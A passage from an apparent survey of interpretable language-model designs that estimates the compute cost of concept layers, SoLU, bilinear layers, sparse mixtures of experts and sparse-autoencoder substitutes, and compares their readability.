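The two columns use different sets of benchmarks, so a fall from one to the other is not a loss of ability.

Measuring a compute penalty requires comparing two designs trained in the same way, but Steerling-8B and the models it was compared with differ in their data, training methods and age. These differences can easily outweigh the effect of a concept layer, so the comparison doesn't show that the penalty is negligible or negative, even though Steerling-8B beats two models that took more compute. After its main training run, for example, Steerling-8B trained on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code and a gentler blanking schedule. This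 added only about an eighth to the amount of text, but it raised the average score by 10 percentage points, which is more than the six-point gap between Steerling-8B and the other models' average. The score on a test of school mathematics rose from 14.0% to 44.4%.

The same reasoning applies to results that look bad for Steerling-8B. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, leads it by 10 points before instruction training and 21 points after. Madsen and colleagues trace several of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to causes unrelated to interpretability, including the blanking schedule and a shortage of mathematics and code in the original data. The benchmark set-ups may also differ, because the other models' scores come from published reports. OLMo 2 scores 79.8% on one science test, compared with 46% to 53% for the other models, and part of that gap may come from a different way of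 asking the questions.

Measuring the penalty at this scale would require training the same diffusion model on the same data without the concept layer, which would take roughly another 160,000 A100 hours.

### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues also tracked whether the layer does its job better as models grow, using four measures:

- **Concept loss** is the error in detecting which named concepts a chunk contains. Lower is better.
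- **Independence loss** measures the overlap between the named and learned parts. Lower is better.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual. Higher is better.
- **Concept alignment** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name.

All four improved with compute in both the autoregressive and the diffusion models. The table compares Steerling-8B's actual values with two forecasts, one that uses total compute and one that treats model size and amount of text separately.

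| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that independence loss turned out better than predicted, which is true of the forecast based on compute. But it was two and a half times worse than predicted by the forecast based on model size and training text, which fit the small models more closely.

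The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence by itself that the model detects concepts. The loss averages over all 33,732 concepts, and the labelling model assigned about eight to a typical chunk, so a program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would score about 0.0022. The detection score (AUC) of 96.2% in Guide Labs' February announcement is better evidence. It means that, given one chunk that contains a concept and one that doesn't, the model scores the first higher for that concept about 96% of the time.

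Concept contribution counts named and learned concepts together, so readers can't tell from a value of 0.876 how much of a prediction people can read from the labelled list. Concept contribution can also trade off directly against compute. In a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues compressed the learned concepts' numbers to about a fifteenth of their size in Steerling-8B's terms. This left capability unchanged but reduced concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80.

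More weights mainly improved detection and separation, while more text mainly improved alignment. So, as with sparse models, the split between size and text that gives the lowest loss is not best for every measure of interpretability. Steerling-8B's own training was less orderly than the fits suggest. Its alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then slipped, and its independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the training schedules. The later training stage partly reversed the rise in independence loss. All four measures require a concept layer, so they can't show whether Steerling-8B is easier to understand than an ordinary model.

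### What the layer leaves unexplained

The concept layer explains the last step of the computation. The 32 transformer layers beneath it determine which concepts are active, and they are as opaque as those in any other model. If Steerling-8B describes a contract as invalid, the layer can show that a concept for contract law raised the score of "invalid", but not how the model reached that conclusion. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable. Their guarantee covers particular questions, such as how much each concept contributed to an output.

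In a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader argued that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Madsen and colleagues' design partly addresses this objection. The concepts feed directly into the scores, so removing a concept's contribution changes each score by exactly the amount shown. However, a concept may still carry information that its name doesn't describe, and the training objectives reduce this leakage without ruling it out.

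Steering experiments offer some evidence that the concepts affect what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues pushed the model's internal state towards a chosen concept while it wrote, and a language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average rose from 0.03 to 1.07, but the writing became less fluent. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however hard they pushed. Madsen and colleagues concluded that training had not included such pushes, so they added short phases that taught the model to respond to them. The final model scored 1.25. Its steered writing was better than before those phases, but still slightly less fluent than its writing without steering.

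Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the finding that the penalty for interpretability is small, because it serves Steerling-8B through Clarity, a product introduced in June 2026. The company has released the model's weights, so outsiders can check the model's explanations, but they would have to train matched models with and without the layer to measure the penalty independently.

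## Training experiments with modular and simplified layers

Steerling-8B's concept layer explains only the last step of a prediction. Other researchers have changed the transformer layers that compute the earlier steps, mostly the feedforward layers, which contain the model's neurons. An ordinary feedforward layer multiplies the model's internal state by a matrix of weights to get one number per neuron, applies an activation function to each number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Researchers report that several changes to this layer require little or no extra compute, and that one of them reduces compute.

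### Softmax linear units

Transformers often use an activation function called GeLU, which treats each neuron separately. It passes on large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the neurons compete, called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its fraction, so it leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron passes through at nearly full strength, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks, which favors aligning features with single neurons during training.

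On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. If both models trained on the same text, the SoLU model used about 1.4 to 2 times as much compute to reach the same performance. The loss fits the theory that ordinary models gain capacity by overlapping their features.

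Elhage and colleagues removed the penalty by adding LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, after SoLU. They then trained models with and without SoLU, from 10 million to 50 billion weights, and converted each difference in loss into a multiplier on model size. A multiplier of 2× would mean that a SoLU model matched an ordinary model with twice as many weights. All the multipliers were between 0.95× and 1.05×, and the largest model's was 1.01×. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. The researchers did not tune any settings for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate its performance.

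To find out whether the neurons had become easier to understand, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages of text that activated it strongly, and spent a minute or two deciding whether a single idea explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 50-billion-weight model, which has 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which chance could easily produce. The rise may have been smaller because larger models' neurons represent subtler ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

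The normalisation step also weakens the constraint. SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm scales it back up if no stronger feature is active. One researcher examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about 1,000 passages by whether they fitted that interpretation. After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely than before to come from passages that didn't fit. This check was informal and not blinded. The result supports the researchers' suspicion that SoLU hides some features the model still needs. If it does, someone who looked only at SoLU's output could wrongly believe they had understood everything.

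The penalty is therefore about 1× partly because the design allows overlap again. The blinded ratings could not reveal this because they covered only strong activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the rating method and consider it a poor guide for designing models whose neurons each have one meaning.

### Bilinear layers and attention

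Another option is to remove the activation function altogether. A bilinear layer multiplies the internal state x by two different matrices, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and applies a third matrix:

output = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

Each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the weights alone determine how much each pair counts. In an ordinary layer, the effect of a weight depends on which neurons are active, so researchers usually have to study the layer on example text. They can analyse a bilinear layer directly from its weights, and the results apply to any input.

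In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million weights until they reached a loss of 3.0 nats. Each model combined bilinear or SwiGLU feedforward layers with ordinary or bilinear attention. (SwiGLU, a standard modern layer, is a bilinear layer with an activation function on one of its two branches.) Switching the feedforward layer made almost no difference. Bilinear attention, which multiplies two attention patterns together instead of applying softmax to one, made training slightly less efficient, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more training text.

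Bilinear attention also added about 10% more weights. Counting both increases gives a compute penalty of roughly 1.14×. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than ordinary attention. The estimate treats every training step as equally fast, although ordinary attention ran much faster because it had specialised code.

The experiment doesn't show how the penalty changes with scale. Bilinear models did much worse in an earlier trial with smaller networks, but Riggs attributes this to training settings that others had tuned closely for an ordinary model of that size.

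Riggs did not test whether the 500-million-weight models were easier to understand. Earlier work found interpretable structure in the weights of bilinear layers in toy tasks, image classifiers and small language models. Deep models are harder to interpret because each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial the network computes, so ten layers can produce terms of degree 1,024. Riggs accepts that expanding a deep model term by term would fail, and is working on ways to find circuits in the weights.

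### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feedforward layer with several, called experts. It processes each token in three steps:

1. A router calculates a score for every expert from the model's internal state.
2. The router keeps the few highest scores and converts them into shares that add up to 1. With two experts selected, scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 0.73 and 0.27.
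3. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their shares.

The layer saves compute by skipping the experts that the router doesn't select. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and two selected per token, it stores 16,384 neurons but computes only 4,096 of them.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that a mixture-of-experts layer is mathematically the same as one very wide feedforward layer in which most neurons are zero for any given token. This could make it easier to interpret, because a wide layer has more neurons to divide among features, and features interfere less when few neurons are active at once. But ordinary mixture-of-experts models have only a modest number of experts, each of which may handle many unrelated subjects, and most neurons inside a selected expert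 are active. The interpretable versions try to fix one or both of these problems.

### Monet: a quarter of a million experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave every layer 262,144 experts in the hope that each would handle a single concept. Storing them separately would take an enormous amount of memory, so Monet builds each expert from two interchangeable halves. With 512 versions of each half, there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations.

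Some of the experts have recognisable specialities, such as chemical compounds or US states. Two experts respond to "Bay", one in phrases such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". Deleting experts provides stronger evidence of specialisation. In a model trained on computer code, Park and colleagues deleted the experts that mainly handled Python. The model's score on Python problems fell by 30.6 percentage points, while its scores on five other programming languages fell by an average of 1.1 points. In a general model, they deleted the 4.1% of experts most closely associated with toxic text. The probability of a toxic response to provocative prompts fell from 93% to 77%, and average benchmark scores did not change.

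Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The better of Monet's two versions was slightly weaker than the dense model at every size. With 4.1 billion weights, it averaged 51.1% across eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion. With 1.4 billion weights, it averaged 47.8%, compared with 48.4% for a dense model with 1.3 billion.

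The Monet paper doesn't compare models at equal compute, but its results allow a rough estimate. Monet's program multiplies by all of the expert halves, including those the router doesn't select, so its compute is roughly proportional to its total number of weights. Interpolating between the dense models' scores suggests that a dense model with about 2.9 billion weights would match the larger Monet, and one with about 1.1 billion would match the smaller. The compute penalties are then about 1.4× and 1.25×. When the prompts include five worked examples, the same method gives 1.6× and 1.3×. An error of half a percentage point in the larger Monet's average score would change its estimated penalty by around 15%, so the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the penalty grows with model size.

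Monet's approach may also become harder to train as the number of experts grows. Gao and colleagues warn in their survey of intrinsic methods that with so many experts, a router can easily overuse some and underuse others.

### MoE-X: fewer active neurons in each expert

Yang and colleagues' own design, MoE-X, keeps the number of experts small and reduces the number of active neurons in each one. It sets negative activations to exactly zero, and its router favours the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. In a chess model, replacing GeLU with this rule cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

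Chess is a convenient test because researchers can check neurons against the actual position on the board. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models to predict the written records of games, one character at a time. They then calculated two scores, each between 0 and 1. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the board, averaged over many facts. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together reveal the state of the board.

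| Chess model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, version with higher scores | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are nearly equal, but the readability scores vary widely. Most of MoE-X's improvement in reconstruction over the ordinary mixture of experts comes from setting negative activations to zero. MoE-X still scores 0.829 without the special router.

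SoLU and Monet score worse than the ordinary dense model here, although their developers found them more readable. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts cannot specialise independently because they share halves. The designers of a competing method ran this test on only one layer of a small chess model, so it doesn't refute the earlier results. It does show that a design can look readable on one measure but not another.

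The comparison is not at equal training compute either. The dense and mixture-of-experts models used the same number of weights per token, but MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model. If that model was trained for as long as the others, counting its compute would roughly double MoE-X's total.

The researchers also trained MoE-X on web text, where it had a lower loss than GPT-2-style dense models. But it also used more weights per token, 180 million versus 124 million for the small models and 555 million versus 354 million for the medium ones. An ordinary mixture of experts of the same size is a fairer comparison. On one collection of web pages, MoE-X's loss was 0.056 nats higher than the ordinary mixture's in the small version and 0.043 nats lower in the medium one. On the worked example's baseline curve, those gaps correspond to penalties of about 1.4× and 0.7×. Results on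 three other collections of text are also mixed, so the extra restrictions do not clearly reduce capability at this scale.

The researchers tested interpretability on web text by having a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, then checking whether the descriptions predicted which passages would activate those neurons. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the medium one did better.

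### Experts with a single linear neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function. For each token, the layer selects eight neurons in each of 16 parallel channels, so 128 neurons are active. Within one channel, the output is

output = Σ gᵢ · wᵢ(out) · (wᵢ(in) · z)

where z is the internal state, gᵢ is the share given to neuron i, and the sum covers the eight selected neurons. Each neuron has one list of weights for reading the internal state and another for writing to it. Once the layer has selected its neurons, everything else it does to the token is linear, so researchers can study it with ordinary linear algebra.

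Scoring every neuron separately would use up the compute that this sparsity saves. The layer instead calculates two short lists of scores and gives each neuron a different pair, one from each list. Two lists of 100 scores are enough to choose among 10,000 neurons.

Schug ran an IsoFLOP sweep at four budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with models of up to four billion weights. The sweep compared the new layer with two dense layers, an ordinary mixture of experts, and PEER, an earlier design whose single-neuron experts have an activation function. Schug reports that the new layer improved perplexity across the budgets. This implies a penalty below 1×, but Schug doesn't convert the improvement into a compute ratio. The comparison may understate the benefit, because Schug chose the training settings by tuning a dense model.

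Another experiment separates the effect of linear neurons from that of sparse selection. At the largest budget, a model with linear neurons had a perplexity of 18.19. Adding an activation function raised the perplexity to between 20.64 and 21.09, which corresponds to a loss at least 0.13 nats higher. Within this design, linear neurons therefore improved the model's predictions as well as making the layer easier to analyse.

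These training runs are very small, and GPT-3 used about 50,000 times as much compute as the largest budget. Schug also counts arithmetic operations rather than training time, so the layer could use fewer FLOP and still take longer to train on current chips.

The evidence on readability comes from an even smaller model, with four layers, trained on children's stories. Tokens with similar roles, such as characters' names, tended to use similar sets of neurons. Schug also took simple facts from the stories, such as "The turtle was slow", and replaced the set of neurons selected for one noun with the set selected for another. This moderately shifted the model's prediction towards the second noun's adjective. Schug did not run these tests on an ordinary model, so they don't show how much the new layer improves readability.

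### Parts trained on separate data

Developers can also decide in advance what each part of a model will learn. FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts design from the Allen Institute for AI, lets organisations train experts on their own data and combine them afterwards. Gradient routing trains a single network but limits which weights each kind of data can change. For example, text about a dangerous subject might change only a part of the network that developers can later remove.

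With these methods, people can tell where a part's knowledge came from, but not how the part works. A fair compute penalty would include the compute used to train every part and any shared model the parts build on. The baseline would be a single model trained on all the same data without these restrictions.

### Costs and readability compared

Of the designs with measured results, only Schug's has a full IsoFLOP sweep. The other penalties in the table are estimates from models of different sizes or from differences in loss.

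| Design | Largest model tested | Compute penalty | What became readable | How researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with normalisation | 50 billion weights | About 0.95× to 1.05× against dense | Some neurons, while other features may be hidden | Blinded ratings of strong activations |
| Bilinear layers and attention | About 500 million weights | About 1.14× against dense | The weights, in principle | Not tested in these models |
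| Monet | 4.1 billion weights | About 1.25× to 1.6× against dense | Experts | Examples and deletion of experts |
| MoE-X | 555 million weights used per token | About 0.7× to 1.4× against an ordinary mixture of experts | Neurons | Facts about a chessboard; descriptions written by a language model |
| Single linear neurons | 4 billion weights | Below 1× against dense; no ratio given | Sets of neurons selected together | Clustering and swapping in a four-layer model |

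### What a penalty below 1× would mean

The penalty can be below 1× when measured against a fixed baseline, because developers may not have found the best design. A restriction that rules out the standard design can lead researchers to a better one. For instance, sparse selection lets a model store many more weights for the same amount of arithmetic.

If the saving is real, the constraint is an efficiency gain like any other, and the constrained design should become the new baseline. Its penalty then returns to 1×, so the interpretability gap does not stay negative. The new baseline is also easier for people to understand than the old one.

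A readable design can show a low penalty just because the baseline is outdated. By Chu and colleagues' figures, a design with a penalty of 0.8× against a dense transformer would have a penalty of about 2.7× against a good mixture of experts. Schug's comparisons with PEER and the ordinary mixture of experts are therefore more informative than those with dense layers.

Mixture-of-experts models, which developers adopted for their efficiency, may also be more readable than dense ones. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that toy versions had more single-meaning neurons than dense networks at comparable loss, though only on synthetic data. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied 12 existing language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of computer code, from only a few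 neurons. A single neuron was often enough in mixture-of-experts models, while dense models usually required several. The difference from dense models was larger for models that activate a smaller share of their experts.

Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which gave the experts an advantage because the router had already partly sorted the tokens. Even so, their results suggest that the move to sparser models, which developers made to save compute, has also made individual neurons easier to interpret.

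To measure how readability affects efficiency, researchers have to separate it from a design's other features. Schug's layer combines sparse selection, which saves compute regardless of readability, with linear neurons, which make the layer easier to analyse. It should therefore be compared with a model that has the same sparse selection but no restriction on its neurons. Schug's test of activation functions makes this comparison at one compute budget, and the restriction helped. The comparison of MoE-X with an ordinary mixture of experts is similar, and the result was mixed.

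If large developers continued to ignore a design with a measured penalty of 0.8×, the reason might be that the saving disappears at larger scale or in actual training time, or that they haven't tried the design. A larger sweep that recorded both FLOP and chip time, with both designs tuned equally well, could distinguish between these explanations.

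## Evidence from ordinary models that were not built to be interpretable

The penalties so far come from training a constrained model and comparing it with an ordinary one. Researchers can also replace one part of a finished model with a readable substitute, measure how much worse the model predicts, and express that decline as lost training compute. In the best-known case, GPT-4 with a substitute at one layer predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This tenfold gap measures the damage from the substitution, not the extra compute needed to train an interpretable model.

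### GPT-4 with one layer's output replaced

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal state five sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder approximates this state as a weighted sum, as Steerling-8B's concept layer does, and uses only the few strongest features for each token.

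The conversion to compute then works as follows:

1. Run GPT-4 on some text as far as the chosen layer.
2. Replace the internal state with the autoencoder's approximation, and let the remaining layers finish the prediction.
3. Measure the loss.
4. Estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach that loss, and divide by GPT-4's training compute.

The result was a loss corresponding to "10% of the pretraining compute of GPT-4". Gao and colleagues preferred this measure to the usual score, which compares the damage with the effect of setting the layer's output to zero:

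loss recovered = 1 − (loss with substitute − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on that measure. The score overstates how well the autoencoder works, because zeroing the internal state practically destroys the model and almost any substitute does well by comparison. If zeroing raises the loss by 10 nats, an autoencoder that scores 98.2% still raises it by 0.18 nats. On the worked example's baseline curve, that increase gives a model trained with 10²² FLOP the same loss as one trained with about 10% as much compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure is about 0.5%.

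*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) applied the same reasoning to other autoencoders, using Chinchilla's scaling curves. Inserting one of the best autoencoders then available usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that researchers seldom have the right scaling curve for the model they are studying. He also thought that autoencoders could be useful despite the loss in performance.

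### Why 10% does not mean a penalty of 10×

The compute penalty depends on the minimum compute needed to train a readable model to a given loss, and GPT-4's training compute is not that minimum. GPT-4 was trained without the autoencoder, so its later layers never adjusted to the approximation. A model trained with the autoencoder from the start might reach the same loss with much less compute. However, the substitution made only one layer's output readable, and making the whole network readable might take far more compute. The 10× figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the penalty for building a readable GPT-4.

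GPT-4 itself is unchanged, so nobody has to give up the missing 90%. The 10% figure shows how incomplete the autoencoder's description of the layer is. The features leave out information that the later layers use, and making that information useful took most of GPT-4's training compute.

A better score would not guarantee a better explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reproduce every internal state perfectly with one active feature at a time. Nobody would learn anything from that autoencoder, because it would only list all possible states.

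The problem also seems to get harder as models grow. With the number of active features held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew. The fitted curves also matched the data better when they included an error floor. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the internal state may have a structure that a sum of a few features cannot capture.

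### Newer substitutes

Much of the damage disappears if the rest of the model can adapt. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lightly fine-tuned language models around autoencoders already in place, which reduced the loss by 0.01 to 0.17 nats. For a model trained with 10²² FLOP on the worked example's curve, closing a 0.17-nat gap is equivalent to a factor of about nine in compute. However, fine-tuning changes the model that people wanted to explain, so the result is closer to a constrained model than to an explanation of the original.

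The choice of substitute also matters. A transcoder imitates a feedforward layer by computing the layer's output from its input, using features that are mostly inactive. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) added a direct linear path from input to output to handle the simple part of the calculation. At all three sizes tested, this version raised the model's loss less than an ordinary transcoder or a sparse autoencoder did, and its features were easier to interpret.

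To follow a computation from start to finish, researchers have to replace many layers at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) did this for the feedforward layers of an 18-layer model and called the result a "replacement model". In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that replacing several layers produces interactions that tests on single layers don't reveal, partly because each autoencoder uses capacity on information carried forward from earlier layers. They trained each later autoencoder only on what the earlier layer could not predict. Because of these interactions, the 10% figure for one layer of GPT-4 can't establish how much capability a complete replacement would lose. A replacement can also predict well while skipping steps that the original model takes, because training rewards it for using few features.

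*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each of the 48 attention and feedforward weight matrices in GPT-2 Small as the product of two sparse matrices. This adds a row of new units between the two, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Together, the sparse matrices have about a third as many nonzero weights as the originals.

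At first, the errors accumulated across layers and the loss was 3.90 nats. Yan and colleagues then adjusted the nonzero weights without adding any, which lowered the loss to 3.44. On the worked example's curve, that improvement corresponds to about a fivefold increase in compute. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the training from scratch.

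The apparent saving of more than 99% leaves out the text on which GPT-2 originally trained. Anyone without a dense model to start from would have to do both the original training and the conversion. To show that the constraint doesn't reduce capability, the converted model would also have to match the original GPT-2, rather than another sparse model. And keeping one weight in three is a much milder constraint than OpenAI's one in 1,000. Even so, conversion may produce a readable model with less compute than sparse training, and unlike the bridges between OpenAI's sparse and dense models, it doesn't need a second network trained from scratch.

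*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also works on the weights, and decomposes a whole language model. It splits the weights into components that add up to the originals, so the prediction changes only when researchers switch off the components that supposedly don't matter for a given input. Its training deliberately looks for harmful combinations of deletions, which addresses the weakness that Drori found in pruning. But when Yan and colleagues tried the method on a single GPT-2 matrix, it didn't match the dense model's loss closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits. (They were promoting a competing method.)

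A sparse substitute can preserve most of a layer's function, but written descriptions of the substitute's neurons preserve almost none of it. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one feedforward layer with a sparse substitute called a transcoder and had a language model describe each of its neurons. A language model then predicted each neuron's activity from its description and the surrounding text, and they fed these predictions back into the network. The loss rose about as much as if they had set the transcoder's output to zero.

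### Reading the original neurons

If people could read an ordinary model's own neurons, they wouldn't need to use a substitute and accept its errors, and constraining a model to be interpretable would have less benefit.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features. The main test was subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the top contributors, and froze the rest at their average values. If a circuit is good, the model keeps the preference when everything outside the circuit is frozen and loses it when only the circuit is frozen.

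About 200 of the roughly 460,000 neurons in the model's feedforward layers were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller, even though Arora and colleagues allowed them to include the autoencoder's error as a component. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers studied the layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, instead of the neurons' own activity. Switching to the neurons' activity made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and estimating each neuron's contribution more accurately closed the remaining gap.

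In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, the state, and changing their activity changed the answer. These tasks are narrow, and a small circuit for verb agreement doesn't imply a small circuit for writing a legal argument. But the same limit applies to the 20 Python tasks on which OpenAI's sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones. Better methods for finding circuits in the dense model might have changed the result of OpenAI's comparison.

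Cammarata makes the broadest claim for ordinary neurons. The audits of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tests were different, so the contrast mainly shows how much the result depends on the method. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and notes that the percentages change depending on how weak activations are treated.

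Cammarata's experiments with image models bear more directly on the compute penalty. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer rose to 99–100%. Smaller versions were also readable, but their neurons covered broader ideas, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger model had several for particular kinds. If language models behave the same way, architectures that learn better could also be more readable, and the supposed trade-off between capability and interpretability would partly reflect poor architectures. However, an image classifier is a much simpler case, and Cammarata, who ran the experiments, also judged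 how readable the neurons were.

Shone and Dunlap focused on what a neuron contributes to the output, because a neuron can respond to very different texts but have the same effect on the output in each. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both in a passage about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

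Readable neurons in ordinary models already have some practical value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests them for detecting harmful text and steering a model's behaviour. At detection, they generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. At steering, they were about as good as trained methods. A model constrained to be interpretable would have to improve on these results to justify its extra compute.

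### How many neurons a person would have to read

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model depends mainly on its most strongly activated neurons. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every forward pass. The loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. From these, a language model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though automated scores of this kind are disputed.

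The 2.9% rise in loss looks larger when converted to compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on the worked example's curve, it is equivalent to losing about 80% of the training compute. This is fairly close to the reduction for GPT-4, although Tigges and colleagues made the activations in every layer sparser and used the model's own neurons. The weak activations that people would like to ignore evidently contain much of what the model learned late in training.

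inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise and counted how many neurons each of 23 models needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The increase was sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in Granite, whose models covered a narrower range of sizes. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, about 18% of the active neurons remained, compared with the 7.8% kept in the other experts.

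Arora and colleagues' circuits show that explaining one verb does not require reading 286,000 neurons. Being sure that nothing else was going on would require accounting for far more neurons than the explanation does.

### Interference between connections

Labelling the neurons would still leave the connections between them unexplained. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, studies these connections in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and its parts pass information through an internal state of only 256 numbers.

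Each input token has a direct effect on the score of each possible next token, for a total of 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, effects. The model calculates them all from two tables that hold about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't set each effect separately. Strengthening a useful effect also alters others. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weight" for an effect that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

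For example, the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection does nothing useful, and the model gets the word right because other parts of the network outweigh it. A researcher who interpreted the model by reading its largest weights would wrongly conclude that it had learned something about the sequence "INutions".

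Turner and colleagues replaced the feedforward layer with a transcoder and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million connections. They measured each connection's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the output, and removed the least effective ones first.

| Share of connections kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
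|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3 million | Large |

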